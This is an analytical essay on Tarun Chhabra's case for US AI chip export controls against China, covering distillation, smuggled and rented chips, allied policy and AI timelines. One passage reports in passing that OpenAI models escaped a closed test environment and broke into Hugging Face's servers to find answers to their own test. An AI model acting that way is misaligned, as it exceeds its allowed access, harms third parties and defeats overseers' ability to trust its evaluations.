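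Two points support his view. First, release dates understate the US lead, since Anthropic's staff were using a version of its Mythos Preview model six weeks before selected partners got it in April 2026. On Scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would reach that model's level in March 2027, 11 months after those partners got access. Second, the gap may be growing again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

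### Distillation and the missing year

Chhabra attributes the small gap between Chinese and American models to distillation. A Chinese developer trains its own model, then sends Claude or GPT large numbers of questions and uses the answers to refine that model. American developers forbid this, and Anthropic says Chinese companies get around the ban by using thousands of fraudulent accounts. Chhabra concedes that distillation keeps a developer behind the frontier, since it can only copy a model that already exists. Without distillation, he said, the American lead would be closer to 18 months.

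That would mean distillation saves Chinese developers between nine months and a year. Chhabra gave no calculation for this. Eighteen months is the midpoint of the 12-to-24-month range in *2028*, but Anthropic presents that range as a lead America might secure if it stopped both distillation and chip leakage. An 18-month gap would also be longer than the largest Epoch AI has recorded since 2023, which was 14 months.

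Some indirect support comes from scaling01, who found that from about August to October 2025 onwards, leading Chinese developers improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index despite having less compute. Large-scale distillation would produce that pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Following is easier than leading, companies can aim their training at well-known tests, and scaling01 had picked out the two fastest-improving Chinese developers. He concluded that nobody knows how much distillation contributes. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) call its influence only "plausibly significant". Baker thinks that Chinese developers would have very capable models without it. The 18-month figure is best treated as a guess by an interested party, though the direction is probably right.

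A partial test of Chhabra's number began in the autumn. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that tighter blocks on distillation by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with Washington's new limits on overseas data centres, were delaying Chinese flagship models such as GLM-5.5. Because the two restrictions came together, even a much wider gap in 2027 would not show how much of it was due to the blocks on distillation.

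Chhabra says that copying a model still takes chips: "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen." The copier needs compute to train the underlying model and then to serve it. RAND makes the related point that a country short of compute can still produce one excellent model, because even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. The shortage limits how many developers a country can keep near the frontier, how many experiments they can run and how many people can use the resulting models. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, told ChinaTalk that this shortage compounds, because a company that can serve one million users instead of ten million collects less data and revenue, and so buys fewer chips for its next model.

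This explains how one good Chinese model can coexist with a severe shortage, but it weakens Chhabra's case at the frontier, where the stakes are highest. If a sixth of America's compute is enough for a model a few months behind, the shortage hurts China more in global diffusion and adoption than at the frontier. A state hacking group could use such a model without the compute needed to serve ten million users. RAND expected the shortage to hurt China more at the frontier as training runs grew. Its commentary also predicted that China would match American models in 2025, but China did not do so on Epoch's index.

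### Algorithms, smuggled chips and rented data centres

Colin Kahl, the podcast's host, offered Chhabra other explanations, including that Chinese engineers have found better algorithms. CAISI found some evidence of efficiency. On five of seven benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, a similarly capable American model. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms takes compute, so the side with more chips should also make more algorithmic progress. Heim broadly agrees, but he said that ideas leak, and that learning how a leading American model works is a matter of going to the right parties in San Francisco. A follower can therefore benefit from experiments it lacked the compute to run.

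Kahl also mentioned smuggled chips. According to *2028*, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China, and US government and media reports say DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. That is a lot of compute for one developer, though much less than Huawei got through TSMC.

Renting probably matters more for the largest companies. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The best evidence is that Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

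Chinese companies would hardly bother to smuggle chips and rent computing power if Chinese factories could supply them, so this is consistent with Chhabra's premise. Both practices are also evidence that the controls had not cut China off. Better algorithms could weaken his premise by making chips matter less, but so far they seem to have reduced China's handicap without removing it.

### Closing the ways round a chip ban

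In his Senate statement, Chhabra called controls on physical chips "necessary but insufficient" and asked for action on three ways Chinese companies can get around them. A company can rent chips from a cloud provider outside China, so there is no export to license. It can buy access to an American model through an API, which lets its software send requests to the developer's servers, and so benefit from American compute without owning any. It can also set up a subsidiary in a third country and do either of these while appearing to be a local customer.

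Congress and the Commerce Department have mostly worked on cloud rental. In January 2026 the House passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22. The Senate had not passed it by May, when Anthropic published *2028*. In November, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access.

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to majority Chinese-owned companies everywhere, including subsidiaries abroad. Chhabra explained that these subsidiaries are still subject to China's national security laws, and that Anthropic did not want its models to help Chinese platforms win customers around the world. He said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no other frontier developer had gone so far, and that Anthropic had put national security ahead of its near-term profit.

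The rule works on customers who are honest about who owns them, but it does little to stop distillation through fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic was still blaming for China's progress ten months later. The company now wants a law stating explicitly that such distillation is illegal, and it wants American developers to be allowed to share what they know about it with one another and with the government. Sharing would help, Baker said, because each developer can see only what happens on its own platform. Large-scale renting should be easier to police, because a cloud provider can examine a contract, a paying tenant and months of heavy use, whereas a distiller can spread its questions over thousands of accounts that look ordinary.

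## How export controls are supposed to buy time

Chhabra expects China's shortage of compute, and the advantage it gives the United States, to end. He told ChinaTalk there is "next to no likelihood" that Washington can stop China from building its own chip industry. He claims only that export controls delay that industry, and that the United States can use the years in between.

### "Buy it until you can make it"

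Chhabra says China has entered one industry after another in the same way. Chinese companies first buy the foreign product. When they learn to make it themselves, Beijing shuts out the American supplier. Subsidies then help them take that supplier's customers abroad once they can produce in bulk. In his Senate statement, Chhabra linked the pattern to "dual circulation", a Chinese strategy of reducing the country's dependence on the world while increasing the world's dependence on China. He concludes that Washington can't keep China "addicted" to American technology, and he challenged ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, to name a sector where that had worked.

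One objection is that American restrictions drove Beijing to its industrial strategy. Chhabra accepts that the actions against ZTE and Huawei played a part, but he says the strategy is decades old. On this view, the restrictions may have sped it up but did not create it. He seems to have been more hopeful in 2020, when he and his co-authors recommended controls that would keep China dependent on imported AI chips.

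### Why he ranks machines above chips

Chhabra told the Senate that chipmaking equipment is America's "most durable leverage" in AI. A smuggled chip adds a fixed amount of compute and then becomes obsolete, while a full set of machines produces new chips for years. He also considers the machines exceptionally hard to copy.

Chhabra says buyers can stockpile chips, but not a full suite of chipmaking equipment. He also says allied controls on equipment came too late to prevent buyers from stockpiling it, which makes the contrast weaker than he first suggests. Buyers cannot easily store years of spare parts and expert maintenance, so he wants to restrict components and servicing next to make the machines already in China harder to keep running.

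He also wants allied rules to match American ones, and countrywide bans as well as restrictions on particular factories. He says American factories should not use Chinese tools, because doing so gives Chinese toolmakers information, legitimacy and market share. Congress is considering part of this programme. The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict equipment sales to China, according to *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026).

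### A fixed gap or the widest possible one

Under the "n minus 2" policy, Washington would allow the sale of each chip once American companies had two newer generations. China would stay behind, but the chips it could buy would improve as fast as American technology did. Under Jake Sullivan's formula, "as large of a lead as possible", however, the limit on what China can buy can stay fixed while American chips improve, which widens the gap.

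Chhabra prefers Sullivan's formula because he thinks China is preparing to fight the United States. His remark about distillation suggests another reason. On the Freeman Spogli Institute's podcast in summer 2026, he said that even if the gap between models stays constant, the follower's models eventually become capable enough to be a concern. The same applies to a constant gap in chips, because China would still eventually receive each generation.

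The drawback of Sullivan's formula is that it doesn't define when the lead is large enough, so officials have to find the limit by weighing the downsides.

### Two clocks

Whether a delay justifies those drawbacks depends on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose, with made-up dates, that China would match American compute in 2027 if it could buy any chips and machines, and that controls delay this until 2032.

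| Transformative AI arrives | China without controls | China with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Behind | Behind |
| 2029 | Level | Behind |
| 2035 | Level | Level |

The controls change the result only in the 2029 case. In general, if China would catch up in year C without controls, and controls delay that by d years, they change the result only if transformative AI arrives between C and C + d. Chhabra said on the podcast that without controls China might well be leading by now, which implies that C may already have passed. If he is right, the controls change the result as long as transformative AI arrives before China catches up in chips.

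In September 2025, Chhabra told ChinaTalk that everyone should discount Anthropic's three-year forecast for transformative AI "in a healthy way", but that even if one thought it just more likely than not, "or 60% or 70%", it had large implications for strategy. He was using those odds to reason about strategy more than endorsing them. Odds of 60 or 70 percent would leave a 30 to 40 percent chance that transformative AI arrives after September 2028 or never. If China caught up before it arrived, the United States would have made sacrifices for a head start that ended too early.

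Short timelines help his case because the controls don't have to work for long. A delay until 2029 would cover the whole three years.

Chhabra thinks the forecast is holding up. On the podcast he recommended *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and said it may have underestimated the pace. Because he works for an AI developer, the models' actions are better evidence than his opinion. In September 2025, his example of a dangerous capability was cheaply repeating an old data breach. By July 2026, OpenAI models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to their own test. One incident cannot show how fast AI is progressing, but this one suggests that progress has not stalled, and a stall would have badly damaged his argument.

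The example also assumes that transformative AI arrives on a particular date. If its effects build up over a decade or more, a lead in 2029 is worth less, because China could catch up while most of the benefits are still to come.

### Where China would be without controls

When people cite Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, Chhabra asks where China would be without them. In September 2025 he said the race would be much tighter. By the summer of 2026 he thought it "very possible" that China would be in the lead without the controls.

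The evidence is indirect because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. On the podcast, Chhabra cited the leaders of China's top AI companies, who he said complain one after another about access to compute, but he named none of them. Such complaints are evidence of a shortage, but not of how much of it American rules cause. Beijing is now responsible for some of it. In November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne.

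Chip factories may be a better guide. Schneider said the base case was that without export controls, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would be further along than Intel is today. This is also a forecast, but researchers could test it by comparing SMIC's progress before and after it lost access to particular machines.

They would also have to allow for the possibility that the controls strengthened China's chip industry. If Chinese companies could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted, Beijing would have had less reason to pay for substitutes, and China might now have more compute but a weaker chip industry. Chhabra does not separate the two in his question, but compute matters more for his purposes because he is mainly worried about the next few years.

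The new rule on remote access offers a more direct test of how much compute matters to Chinese developers. Data centres now need a licence for advanced chips that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If Chinese developers fall further behind after losing rented chips, that would suggest how much they relied on the compute. But measures against distillation are tightening at the same time, which will make it harder to tell how much of the change is due to the lost chips.

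### Selling China weaker chips

The main alternative to Chhabra's policy is to sell China chips that are somewhat less advanced than the best. Under this approach, Chinese developers would keep writing software for American hardware, Huawei would lose orders, and the revenue would help American companies stay ahead. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, also argues that tighter export laws would hurt American dominance in world markets.

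Chhabra replies that Beijing wants a fully Chinese supply chain and will drop American chips as soon as it can. He also doubts that software will keep customers for long. Schneider points out that Anthropic trains on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google on its own TPUs, so both have managed without Nvidia's CUDA software. Chhabra says colleagues at Anthropic had been making the same point that week, and that if a company can manage without CUDA, a determined state probably can too.

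He therefore urged the Senate to block sales to China of the H200 and similar chips from any manufacturer. He argued that these chips were too close in performance to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that selling them would give China time to fill the gaps in its own production. He said that if AI kept progressing at its current rate, loosening the controls would come to look like "strategic folly" on the scale of admitting China to the World Trade Organization. The H200 is only one generation older than Blackwell, so selling it was more permissive than the "n minus 2" policy he had already rejected.

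President Trump approved the sales anyway. His administration cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25 percent tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China. Several large internet companies eventually got about 10,000 chips each before Nvidia stopped shipping.

This is strong evidence against Huang's plan, which can keep China dependent on American technology only if Beijing allows the imports. Beijing held them back to reduce that dependence, even though Chinese companies needed compute.

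But Chhabra did not predict this either. In September 2025 he had said that China would "take the chips while they can, of course". Beijing took far fewer than it could have, so the approval did less damage than he feared. The damage could still come if Beijing needs the chips stored in Hong Kong badly enough to let them into the mainland. American export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips have already crossed the border those rules control.

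### Revenue, retaliation and allies

Nvidia made $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in its last quarter of shipments, which gives some idea of the money at stake. If Chhabra is right that China will eventually replace American chips with its own whatever Washington does, the controls cost American companies some years of sales. Losing those sales still matters if the money would have paid for research. Chhabra wants the companies to find customers elsewhere, above all in allied countries and India.

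Anthropic left the trade group in September 2026 because the group opposed three export-control bills that Anthropic supports. The bills are the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track their AI chips, and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review sales of sensitive chips to adversaries. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The defence bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The trade group called that "an eternity", and Chhabra hopes it will prove to be a long time in the AI competition.

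Retaliation is a harder problem for Chhabra. China began restricting exports of gallium and germanium in 2023, and in April 2025 it required licences for rare-earth magnets, with delays of 45 days or more. He says the Biden administration limited such responses by keeping a diplomatic channel open and explaining each step to Beijing. He also warns against a bargain in which America supplies its most advanced technology and China rations basic commodities in return.

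That is a good reason to develop other sources of minerals, as he recommends, but new mines and processing plants take years to build. Until they open, China can threaten American factories whenever Washington tightens export controls. Trump announced the H200 approval after a summit with Xi Jinping. Minerals may or may not have influenced that decision, but export controls can't reliably buy time if a president can trade them away at a summit.

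Schneider thought that damaging relations with Japan and other important countries could matter more over the next 20 years than export controls or whose model is best. Chhabra said the United States can keep both strong alliances and its lead in AI, but only through active diplomacy led by the White House, because allied governments fear losing sales and being punished by China. He added that allies are more willing to act when the United States moves first. His own experience is mixed evidence for this. The Netherlands, Japan and others did adopt controls, but after four years of his diplomacy he was still telling senators that allied rules fell short of American ones.

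### His verdict on the Biden years

Export controls buy less time when they are imposed slowly. Chhabra told the Senate that the Biden administration's work with allies was a "watershed" but did not go far or fast enough. His written statement did not mention that he had coordinated the administration's technology policy.

Chhabra was franker on ChinaTalk, where he admitted as much about his own work. He said officials have to balance industry's interests against national security, and that they fail to do so when one side isn't represented. He still took pride in the bipartisan support for the controls, and credited Matt Pottinger, who had begun the work on the National Security Council in Trump's first term.

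He also admitted that the easiest argument to make publicly in 2022, that computers with advanced chips can model nuclear weapons, was not the best one. It was true, he said, but such work needs too few chips for export controls to affect it much. Officials were already thinking about large language models when they imposed the first controls, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The verdict is believable because it reflects badly on him. It is also useful to his employer, which wants stricter rules.

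### What the time is for

Chhabra wants the armed forces and intelligence agencies to redesign their work around AI, not just give their staff a chatbot. On the podcast he described the military aim as seeing the battlefield more precisely and broadly than the enemy, and acting faster. He thinks an enemy that knew about this advantage would be easier to deter. He also suggested that the Energy Department's national laboratories combine frontier models with their decades of scientific data.

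Chhabra's more ambitious hope is that AI will help American defence factories catch up with China's and perhaps overtake them. He says current models already show promise in supporting robots. But factories take years to build, and he estimates that American models are only six to nine months ahead. For the compute advantage to help American manufacturing catch up, it would have to last much longer than that, or AI would have to speed up factory construction.

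The third use is to build a market that excludes Chinese technology. Chhabra developed this idea in *Testimony of Tarun Chhabra* (2026), which he gave to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission as a Hoover fellow. He called India "the single most important swing state" in the technology competition. He sees India mainly as a place to use AI, because it is unlikely to develop frontier models soon and has one commercial chip factory under construction, while China has more than 40 factories.

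The United States and India have each restricted Chinese telecoms equipment and apps. Chhabra argued that a shared definition of a trusted supplier would create a common market of almost 1.8 billion people, giving companies a strong reason to build for it and drop Chinese suppliers. India would get advanced American chips on the condition that it kept them from reaching China. Chhabra had helped launch the two governments' technology partnership while in office, so he was again asking Washington to continue his own work.

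His proposed framework for trusted AI would help define this market, but he has described it in two ways. He proposed to the Senate that developers follow voluntary standards for testing their models before release and publishing the results. In the India testimony, he called for criteria that would exclude AI suppliers controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. A developer under party control could meet the first standard but not the second, however safe its models were, so countries that care mostly about safety may not want both.

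### Whether a lead leaves room to slow down

A country that is well ahead could also use some of its lead to develop AI more slowly and safely. Chhabra does not suggest this in the ChinaTalk interview, in either testimony or on the Stanford podcast, and everything he wants to do with the time gained assumes that American developers keep going at full speed. On the podcast he did call the problem of making AI systems behave as intended "really, really important", and he supported government testing before release.

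The missing argument might start from the two clocks. In the example, transformative AI arrives in 2029 and China catches up in 2032, so American developers could take up to three extra years and still get there first. If they took four, they would arrive in 2033, after China had caught up. Stricter controls would give them longer. If the relevant lead is instead the gap between today's models, they could take only six to nine extra months.

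Dario Amodei, Chhabra's chief executive, came closer to this argument in September 2026 when he called for chip restrictions together with a global slowdown that China would have to join. Chinese cooperation would remove the danger of China overtaking the United States in AI models during the slowdown. But unless the agreement also covered chips, China could keep building its chip industry, and the American advantage in compute would shrink.
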